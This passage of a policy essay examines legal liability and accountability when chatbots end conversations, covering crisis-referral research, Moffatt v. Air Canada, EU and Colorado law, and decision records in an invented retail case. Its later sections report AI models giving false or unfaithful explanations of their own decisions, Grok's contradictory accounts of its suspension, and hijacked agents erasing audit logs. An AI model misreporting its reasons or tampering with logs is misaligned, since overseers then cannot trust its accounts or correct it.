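The right to sue is the strongest of these provisions because it lets an injured user go to a court that can impose consequences on the company. The published protocol makes a suit easier because a lawyer can compare what the company promised with what it did. The reports could reveal patterns that no single user would notice.

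*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) counts 13 companion chatbot laws in 12 states. All require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements meant to discourage a user from taking a break. None of the 13 laws requires the operator to end the interaction.

This omission is probably fortunate for Samir, because a duty to end chats would push cautious companies to close his at the first dark remark. But the committee's summary of California's law includes no duty to keep talking either. Samir's app showed him a helpline number before it closed the chat. If its protocol was otherwise sound, the operator may have complied fully with the law even though the app left him alone at the worst moment.

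Perez's study of reported AI incidents suggests that a duty to stop can also fail because the technology to carry it out is missing. In 64 of the incidents that involved physical harm, a stop would have been possible but was missing. Perez attributes 51 of these gaps to missing technology and 13 to missing legal authority. Eighteen of the 51 involved chatbots or similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Language models did much of the coding, and Perez treats this breakdown as exploratory. A legal duty to stop dangerous chats achieves little if software can't identify them. In the Raines' case, if their figures are right, identification was not the obstacle, because OpenAI's software had already picked out the messages.

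California came close to requiring chatbots to pause when a user is in crisis. Under the first version of the PAUSE Act, as BillTrack50 describes it, a chatbot would have stopped responding for 20 minutes if a user in crisis sent a second alarming message. An amendment on 14 April 2026, four days after China removed its human takeover requirement, replaced the timer with human review. The first "credible crisis expression" would have produced a warning and the number of a crisis line. A second within 72 hours would have stopped the chatbot from responding until a human moderator had read the exchange in context, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons. The amended bill would also have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment.

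The written reasons are the best part of the bill. They would have created the kind of record that Uber lacked, and a user or a bereaved family would have known that a particular person had made the decision. But the committee's summary mentions no deadline for the moderator, so a user who wrote at midnight might have had no response until morning. Users would also have learned from the warning that repeating themselves would stop the chat, and some might have hidden their feelings as a result.

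Trade groups objected for other reasons. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, argued that the bill should have set safety outcomes instead of prescribing procedures, and that human review could expose users' sensitive conversations. The bill reached the state Senate in May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026), but Perez lists it as not enacted.

### What happens after a user refuses help

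All these rules assume that a chatbot can recognise a suicidal user and that a referral helps. The evidence for the first assumption is much better than the evidence for the second.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had helped to write. The least severe expressed a passive wish not to wake up, and the most severe expressed an intention to die that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7 per cent of conversations they did so in the first reply. Nearly all these referrals named a specific service, such as a crisis line.

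This result is impressive, but the study tested only fairly direct statements in English, so it doesn't measure how well chatbots detect suicidal intent in general. Real users may only hint at their intent, for example by mentioning that they are giving away a pet. The study also included no harmless messages, so it can't show how often a chatbot would mistake a remark like "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" for a crisis. A company that wants to call a user's parent needs to know that false-positive rate.

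The scripted user then declined help up to ten times with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Samir did much the same, though more rudely. The chatbots' responses now varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help after an average of 0.01 of a possible ten refusals, so it almost always stopped after the first one. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it after an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

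A chatbot that stops mentioning the crisis line may still be checking on the user. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this phase. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals, but once the user changed the subject to medieval history, it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. Repeating a referral is therefore a poor measure of care on its own. Two other findings are harder to excuse. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support, which is close to what the Raines describe. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2 per cent asked what was stopping them from doing so.

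In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner, and they could not tell why. A company therefore can't rely on safety tests of an earlier model when it releases a new one, and an operator's crisis protocol may no longer work as published after its supplier replaces the model. The results may differ in consumer apps, because the researchers used the models without the extra instructions and safety software that companies add.

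Much less is known about how people react to referrals. The study had no human participants, but Nepal and colleagues summarise earlier research. When a search engine shows crisis-line information to people searching about suicide, only a minority call. Efforts to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. People with worse symptoms are usually less willing to seek help. A standard hotline message is therefore likely to fail often with the users who need it most, although it is easy to provide and helps some of them.

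No published experiment seems to compare how people in crisis respond to a refusal, a hotline message and a closed chat, partly because it would be unethical to close chats on suicidal people at random. The PAUSE Act's claim that a pause interrupts rumination is plausible, but so is the fear that the user would feel rejected. Companies could still learn something from their own records, such as whether users whose chats were closed came back, opened a helpline link or repeated the same message in a new chat.

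### Staying, handing over, restricting or ending

A company has four main options, and it can combine them.

| Response | Who has to answer if it fails | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and refer | The operator that wrote the crisis protocol, and the provider whose model has to follow it | Clinicians to write and test the protocol, but nobody live |
| Hand over to a person | The operator for how fast a person arrives and how well trained they are; that person for what they write | Trained staff day and night |
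| Restrict the topic | Whoever decided what the chatbot may not discuss, and whoever tested it | Policy and clinical staff, but nobody live |
| End the chat | Whoever chose the trigger and approved an ending with nothing to follow it | None to end it, but people to check on the user and review the decision |

Continuing the conversation and referring the user to help is the cheapest option that keeps the user in contact, and American law is mostly written on the assumption that companies will do this. But a company can count referrals as success, as OpenAI did with its hundred referrals. Referral works better if the protocol covers what happens after the user refuses. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from courses that teach ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis, in which the helper asks what is keeping the person from getting help and tries to solve that problem. If Samir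 swore when given the helpline number because he had waited an hour on the line last time, a chatbot that asked him why could suggest a text service.

A chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide methods and still talk about the breakup or the debt behind the despair. That could have given Adam's parents much of what they are asking for without ending any conversation. But the restriction needs testing over long conversations, because Nepal and colleagues cite research in which chatbots failed to keep to their safety limits as a chat went on. A restriction can also be too broad. If the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide at all, as ChatGPT allegedly did in 2022, the effect is close to ending the chat for someone who has nothing else to talk about.

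Handing the user over to a person makes responsibility easiest to trace, but it is also the most expensive option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app detects 1,000 credible crises a day and a trained person spends 30 minutes talking to each user. That is 500 hours a day. If each employee can manage seven hours per shift and works five days a week, the company needs about 100 people, and more if the crises cluster at night. Under the PAUSE Act, a moderator might have needed only five minutes per case, partly because the job would have been to read the chat and decide, not to talk to the user. At that rate, about 17 people would have been enough.

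False alarms would take up some of that time, but a mistaken handover does less damage than a mistaken ban. A novelist who finds a counsellor in her chat can explain the scene she is writing and carry on, though she may resent that a stranger has read it. OpenAI considered a version that leaves more control with the user. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the company was exploring one-click calls to friends or emergency services, and a network of licensed professionals reachable through ChatGPT. A user who chooses the handover has agreed to share the conversation, but the many users who refuse help would probably refuse this too.

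Ending the chat makes sense if the chatbot has become the danger, for instance if it has begun to encourage the user to do harm and nobody can correct it in time. The user still needs help, so the company could end the exchange with the model but keep the window open so that a person can take over. A fixed rule against abuse shouldn't be able to close Samir's chat before a person or system has checked whether he is in danger. An operator that allows this puts its rule on swearing ahead of its crisis protocol, perhaps without noticing, because different teams wrote them.

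## Air Canada's chatbot and who pays for an automated mistake

The best-known ruling on whether a company has to compensate a user who loses money because of its chatbot comes from a Canadian dispute over two plane tickets. The ruling would help users if a company wrongly closed their chat or account, but they would still have a lot to prove.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it gives no discount after the trip.

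Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount six days after booking the first one. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Alexander Holburn's summary, *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

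In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called that a remarkable argument. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, he wrote, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The defence would have been odd even without a chatbot, because employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

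After Rivers rejected that argument, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

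He reached this finding without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot on questions about fares might have had a stronger defence.

Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers, but described the terms without filing a copy. Rivers rejected this defence for lack of proof, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline. Air Canada also submitted no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way before taxes and fees. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference in price, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

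A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, though they may follow it if they find it persuasive. The Air Canada ruling has attracted attention well beyond airlines. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) uses it as one of three real cases in a proposal for how financial firms should control AI agents. Colorado has put a similar principle into law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that uses automated decision technology in an important decision about someone cannot offer that use as a defence to liability.

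### Three losses from a closed chat or account

Moffatt got a wrong answer, whereas Dana and Samir lost access. Negligent misrepresentation requires a misleading statement, so it covers a closed chat only if the chatbot also made one. Otherwise the user has to rely on the contract or ordinary negligence. Either way, the company can't blame the software, but the user must still show that the company owed them something, failed to provide it and caused a loss.

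Suppose Dana is using an airline's chatbot to claim a C$400 refund at eleven at night on the last day allowed. She makes her joke about burning down the office, the chat closes, and she misses the deadline. The amount of her loss would be easy to prove. Her case would be very close to Moffatt's if the chatbot had confirmed, just before closing, that it had submitted her claim. Without that confirmation, her case would be weaker, because she could see there was a problem and Moffatt had no reason to suspect one. The airline would argue that she should have phoned or used a web form, which is a fair reply unless the chatbot was the only way to reach the airline at that hour.

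A dispute over a ban from a paid chatbot is mainly about contract. If Dana paid $200 for 30 days and lost her account after ten, she has paid about $133 for days she can't use, plus the price of any unused credits. She would have lost none of this money if the chatbot had only ended a conversation. Her files are harder to value, and she would have to show that she couldn't get them back.

Proving what happened may be even harder. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Dana may be unable to export her chat. Rivers's approach to missing evidence could help her. If the company has the conversation but doesn't produce it, a court may assume it would support Dana.

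Samir could suffer the greatest harm and have the least chance of winning. A court may hesitate to create a general duty to keep talking to somebody, but a company that advertises a companion app to lonely people and publishes a crisis protocol has invited them to rely on it. Samir would still have to prove that closing the chat caused his injury, even though he was already in despair. OpenAI has raised a similar defence in the Raine case. If the record showed that the chat closed just after Samir agreed to let the chatbot help him text a friend, it would be much better evidence than the timing alone.

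### Contract terms and American immunity

A company's terms may permit a mistaken ban. Under a clause like Anthropic's, which allows suspension on suspicion alone, Dana has to show that she was joking and also argue that the company had no real suspicion, used its discretion unreasonably, or wrote an unfair clause.

Other clauses limit how much a user who wins a claim can recover. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. On a $20 monthly plan, the cap would be $240, which would cover Dana's lost subscription but very little of a hospital bill for Samir. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on liability for AI agents, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

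The same OpenAI terms sent most disputes to arbitration, in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge, although they still allowed claims in small-claims court. Arbitration can be quicker, but it usually takes place in private. The tribunal in the Air Canada case published its reasons, so other passengers can read why the airline lost.

American companies may also have immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One part protects online services from liability for action "voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that they consider violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Congress wrote this so that websites could remove users' posts without being sued for it.

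A chatbot company could argue that it closed Dana's account to restrict a violent message. Dana could reply that nobody else could see the message, so the company restricted her access to a service, not anyone's access to material. Her reply seems closer to the statute's wording, but a judge might decide that Congress wanted to protect companies that keep threats off their services.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Section 230 covers AI services. Another part of the law prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but a chatbot generates its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't protect what generative AI produces. Their objection is strong when a chatbot's reply hurts somebody, but weaker for Dana's ban, because she wrote the message that triggered it.

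The requirement of good faith may help her more. A classifier has no good or bad faith, so a court would have to examine the people who decided how to use it. If they knew that only 9 per cent of its flags were right, as in the earlier invented example, and still let it close every account it flagged, they would struggle to show good faith. If they had tested it and reviewed doubtful cases, they could probably defend an occasional mistake.

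### Where newer laws help

Three recent laws give people rights after a harmful or unexplained automated decision, but Dana's ban probably falls outside all of them.

| Law | What a person can get | What it covers | Dana's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Compensation without proving carelessness | Injury, damaged property and destroyed private data | Her loss is mostly financial, and the spreadsheet was for work |
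| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The list doesn't include ordinary chatbot moderation |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | A notice, corrected data and a human review | Decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and health care | The law excludes content moderation |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers free products if a company supplies them as part of its business. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

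The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an overpaid fare or a missed refund, however defective the chatbot is. Users with such losses still depend on contract law and national negligence rules.

The directive doesn't cover the loss of files that a person used even partly for work, a limit meant to prevent too many lawsuits. Dana therefore could not claim for her office spreadsheet. She might claim for family photos, but not if she could download them again at no cost. Locking an account doesn't necessarily destroy the files in it, and the user may have no claim until the company deletes them.

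The directive is more promising for Samir because it covers psychological injury. The injury must affect his general state of health, and a doctor must certify that it is a recognised condition. One terrible night would not qualify, but a breakdown that required treatment might. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Samir could argue that people expect a companion chatbot not to shut out a suicidal user, while the company would reply that he was already ill.

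He would also find it easier to prove his case, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. A company can't use its terms to exclude or cap this liability to the injured person.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Lawmakers are divided over reviving the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The existing directive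 already handles cases like the charger, where a product damages a house. Cases like Dana's, where somebody loses money or work without any physical damage, are harder.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, offers people explanations but not compensation. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if it rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The list includes systems for choosing job applicants, assessing credit and ending work relationships, so a dismissed driver has a better chance of using Article 86 than a banned chatbot user. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, though the Commission had earlier proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems.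 For most chatbot users, the rights against fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR are a more realistic route to an explanation.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 to replace it on 14 May 2026, after companies complained about the burden and the AI company xAI sued. The suit could still have delayed the replacement then, but on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

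The new law applies when software materially influences a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. If a bank's software refuses Dana a mortgage, the bank has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. She can then correct wrong data and request a review by a person who has authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the software. These rules would have been useful in Uber's Dutch case. However, the bank has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could argue that a review would cost too much.

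The law expressly excludes content moderation, fraud prevention and the routine sorting of customer-service requests, which together cover most reasons for closing a chat or an account. It covers employment only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a self-employed Uber driver probably can't use the law either, though the EU's Platform Work Directive would protect them.

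Users can't sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would require less than half of one full-time employee.

The department has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. People subject to automated decisions worry instead that the department will enforce too little, because most mistaken decisions are neither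 egregious nor intentional.

### Dividing the bill

ActuIA explains that under the EU directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, so the operator of Samir's companion app can't simply send him to the model's provider. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists the maker of a defective component among those who can be liable, followed by an importer or representative if the maker is outside the EU. If the model was defective, Samir may be able to claim from either company.

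The companies can then divide the cost by contract, often with an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards Samir €50,000 and the operator pays. If the contract limits the provider's share to the €8,000 in fees that the operator paid last year, the operator bears the other €42,000, even if the provider's model failed to follow a sound instruction. A small operator may have to accept this limit, since a large provider can insist on its standard terms. The provider can defend the limit on the grounds that it can't see every use of its model and may charge very little for each conversation.

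A contract also needs to settle who is responsible when the model changes. Aldridge and Krawciw ask who is accountable if a supplier upgrades a model inside another firm's product, and point out that the results can shift even when no single part is broken. Samir's operator, for example, may have tested its crisis protocol only on last year's model. The operator should bear more of the cost if the provider announced the change and the operator didn't repeat its tests, but the provider should bear more if it gave no notice.

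Colorado's law follows this principle for the decisions it covers. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about known limitations and important updates. In discrimination cases, courts divide fault between the two according to what each did, and a developer isn't liable for a use it didn't intend, document or market. A contract generally can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A similar rule for companion chatbots would give providers a reason to fix dangerous behaviour even when operators have little bargaining power.

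A court or a contract can settle which company pays without anyone identifying the person who made the mistake. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay without finding out who wrote or approved the 90-day answer, whether an outside supplier built the chatbot, or whether anybody had tested it. Finding out could easily have cost more than C$812. Liability without fault helps Samir, who could not search the company's files for signs of carelessness, but it also means that a court may never ask who approved the rule on swearing.

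Colorado's notices have a similar limit. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage, that person can ask for the name of the software, its version number and the company that developed it, but the law doesn't require the bank to name the employee who approved the software's settings.

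## Tracing one wrongly ended conversation back to people

A company can identify which employee approved its software's settings if somebody recorded the name at the time, and it doesn't need a law to do so. An invented case shows what else it has to record.

Dana bought a $240 office chair online, and it arrived with a cracked base. At 9.42 p.m. on 13 November, the last day for claiming a refund, she is arguing with the retailer's support assistant, which runs on another company's model. The assistant has rejected her order number three times. She types that she will burn the shop down if she has to enter it again. The chat closes with only the message "This conversation has ended". The phone line closed at eight. When she calls the next morning, an agent tells her she has missed the deadline.

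### What closed the chat, and who had set it up

The retailer is the operator, and the company that makes the model is the provider. The retailer had given the model a tool for ending chats with customers who threaten staff, but the model didn't use it on Dana's chat. The provider also supplies a classifier, which scored her message 0.57 for violence on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rule at the retailer closes any chat that scores 0.50 or more. That rule closed Dana's chat and discarded the reply the model had already drafted, which apologised and asked for a photo of the label on the box.

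The classifier is a language model that reads a written policy along with each message. Until 2 October, the retailer's policy included a sentence explaining that exaggerations by frustrated customers are not threats. An engineer deleted that sentence while shortening the policy to cut processing costs.

One sentence in a policy can decide a borderline case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested the moderation model ShieldGemma on slurs, including some reclaimed by the groups they target. Adding a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy lowered scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The paper describes these shifts as small next to the threshold of 0.5, but a drop of 0.13 would have lowered Dana's score to 0.44 and left her chat open. Scores for jokes about arson may change by a different amount, which the retailer can check by running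 her message again with the old policy, if it kept a copy.

The head of customer support had approved automatic closing on 14 September, using the provider's default threshold. She or he based the approval on a test in which the classifier got 390 of 400 messages right. The provider had supplied the messages, half of them real threats and half polite complaints. None was a joke. The provider's documentation advised operators to test the classifier on their own chats before letting it act without a person, but nobody at the retailer did so, and nobody reviewed the October edit.

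Dana's complaint reached people who could not act on it. The phone agent filed her call under "late refund". The AI system ended thirty other customers' chats over similar jokes that month, but their complaints are spread across five categories, so neither the engineer nor the head of support has noticed a pattern.

Only the duty manager could reopen a chat, and the last shift had ended at eight. Reopening it in the morning would have done little, because only the refunds team can waive a deadline. If a company lets its reviewers reopen a chat but not make up for what the customer lost because it ended, they can fix only part of the harm.

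### The decision record

The retailer can reconstruct all this only if its software saved the facts when it closed the chat. A decision record for Dana's case needs about ten fields.

| Field | Entry in Dana's case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and chat number | 13 November, 9.42 p.m., chat 88213 | Whether she was still within the deadline |
| What fired | The provider's classifier, then the retailer's rule; the model did not use its tool | Which company and which team to ask |
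| Text the classifier read | Her last message only | Whether it had the context that showed she was joking |
| Versions | Classifier 4.1, policy text of 2 October | Whether an earlier setting would have left the chat open |
| Score and threshold | 0.57 against 0.50 | Whether the case was borderline |
| Approval | Head of customer support for the rule; nobody for the October edit | Who has to explain the setting |
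| Tests | 400 messages, no jokes | Whether the approver made an informed choice |
| Notice | "This conversation has ended" | Whether she could have known how to object in time |
| Complaint and review | Phone call on 14 November, filed as "late refund"; no review | Whether anybody considered her objection |
| Power to reverse | Duty manager for the chat, refunds team for the deadline | Who could have put it right, and when |

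*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that records can't show whether a rule was followed if they lack a fact the rule depends on, however many events the software logged. The paper calls such a rule undecidable. Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve every change to the policy text. If its records have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from them whether the October edit, or any other edit, broke the requirement. The paper also points out that a gap in a log is ambiguous, since it can mean that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it. The retailer's software should therefore write "no review" instead of leaving a blank.

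Investigators can repair very little of this later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in AI agents' text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which passage. With all identifying labels removed, it attributed between 21 and 25 per cent of passages correctly, compared with about 4 per cent at best for the alternatives. But no signal in the assistant's text could reveal who approved a threshold in September.

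Delay is a poor reason for not keeping records, because it can be small. Nian and colleagues report on a checkpoint that examines each action an agent is about to take, allows or blocks it, and signs a record of the result. The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply.

The record also has to be trustworthy in a dispute, when the retailer might want to change it. Software can chain entries so that altering one visibly breaks the links to later ones, and a digital signature lets an outsider check them without relying on the retailer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that somebody who hijacks an AI agent could use it to erase the evidence. The US standards agency NIST has called for logs that the agents can't tamper with.

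### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose Dana opens a new chat and asks the assistant why it cut her off. It replies that it ended the conversation because she had threatened staff. This is false, though it sounds like an admission of responsibility. The model did not end the conversation, and it generated a plausible explanation from what Dana told it.

Something similar happened publicly in August 2025, when the social network X briefly suspended Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok why, and Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers. Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk’s Leadership of AI*.

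If the model had closed Dana's chat with its own tool, its explanation would deserve only a little more weight. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons for doubt. Language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Asking a model to explain a decision may change that decision. And models can produce coherent but misleading reasons, for instance because they tend to produce what users want to hear.

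The best evidence on the other side is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first decision. With the explanations, the predictors made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no access at all to their own workings.

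But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An investigator who read only the first answer would have recorded a principle that the model didn't follow.

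Models can also be wrong about the text they are given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and state what a rejected one lacked. In a pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints named something that was in the profile. Adding the supposedly missing fact changed the models' choices in some later comparisons but not others. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found a related problem in much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. At least 92 per cent of their initial rationales appealed to expected value, so the stated reason hardly helped to predict which change would alter a decision. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does not take models' reasons for refusing requests at face value, partly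 because the models applied those reasons inconsistently to similar content.

The model's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the explanation is that the threat triggered the closure, an engineer can replace "burn the shop down" with "scream", keep everything else the same, and run the chat twenty times. If the model still closes the chat, the stated reason was wrong. The engineer needs the exact versions and instructions to run this test, so the test depends on the decision record too.

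### Who answers for what

Both companies have people in the same five roles, with different things to explain.

| Role | At the retailer | At the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | What counts as a threat, and why one message is enough to close a chat | The default policy and the advice to operators |
| Decision owner | How many harmless chats the rule closes, and why that number is acceptable | The classifier's error rates, including on jokes |
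| Engineer | What the October edit changed, and who checked it | How the team trained and tested the classifier |
| Reviewer | The decision on Dana's complaint, once somebody gets it | What happens to errors that operators report |
| Executive | Why the assistant works at night when nobody else does | Whether operators may let the classifier act without a person |

Hilbert proposes three questions for dividing responsibility: whose choice it was, whether the choice contributed to a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame follows. By these criteria, the head of customer support, who is the decision owner, is most to blame. She chose to close chats automatically and relied on a test that contained no jokes, though anyone who has worked in customer support could have foreseen that customers would make them. The engineer's choice may also have caused this particular closure, and a rerun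 with the old text would show whether it did, but the company let him edit the policy alone.

The provider should explain its default threshold and why its test set left out one of the most common kinds of angry message. Its warning to operators reduces its share of the blame. If it had known that the classifier did badly on jokes and said nothing, it would deserve most of the blame.

These roles are much easier to assign before anything goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends attaching accountability to system owners and approvers named in advance, so that it doesn't depend on "identifying a single decisive actor after the fact". Dana's case may have no such actor, because the conversation probably wouldn't have ended without the default threshold, the missing jokes and the deleted sentence all coinciding. A decision owner has to answer for the combination,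 including the parts other people contributed.

### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It covers AI agents, which can take actions as well as write, so it fits an assistant that can end chats. The minister responsible launched it at Davos in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the regulator expanded it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

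Under the framework, companies should divide responsibilities between leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and set out in contracts what each supplier must do. For example, a "use case owner" at the accounting firm PwC stays accountable for the responsible use of a report-writing system, while the team that built it watches for changes in the model. The retailer had no one assigned to watch for such changes.

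It also recommends giving every agent a unique identity that leads back to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for these identities to distinguish between copies of the same agent. This would matter if the retailer ran forty copies of its assistant and the October edit had reached only half of them. Tracing an agent to a department is less reliable, though, because companies reorganise departments and only people can remember why they approved something. A named role with a current holder works better.

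Two of the framework's recommendations would have helped Dana directly. The first is to deny an action by default when the people who approve it can't be reached, which would have kept her chat open after eight o'clock. The second is to track how often human reviewers override the software and how quickly they respond, to catch rubber-stamping.

Its advice on changes would have helped less. IMDA suggests a full review when a company replaces its model, but a lighter one for minor changes "such as prompt refinements". The engineer's deletion looks like a prompt refinement. It would be better to base the level of review on a change's effect. The retailer could run every edit, however small, on 1,000 old chats and require approval for any that changes the outcome of more than a few.

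When two companies share a system, each may assume that the other keeps the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent. By analogy, the retailer should store the provider's version number next to its own rule. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds that the log should include human approvals, overrides and corrections. Companies easily forget to log these because they happen in meetings and emails.

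### The same chat with a customer in distress

Suppose Samir is disputing the refund. He writes that the shop can keep the money because he won't be around to spend it. The assistant gives him a helpline number, he swears at it, and the chat closes.

This time two classifiers fired. One scored his messages 0.74 for self-harm, which should have alerted the duty manager and kept the chat open. The other scored them 0.81 for abuse, which closes a chat. The software goes through its rules in alphabetical order and stops at the first one that applies, so it followed the abuse rule, although nobody had decided that abuse should take priority over self-harm.

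To show this, the decision record needs extra fields for every active flag, the order of the rules, what help the customer saw, and whether the software alerted anybody. With only the fields from Dana's case, Samir's record would appear to show a correct closure for bad language.

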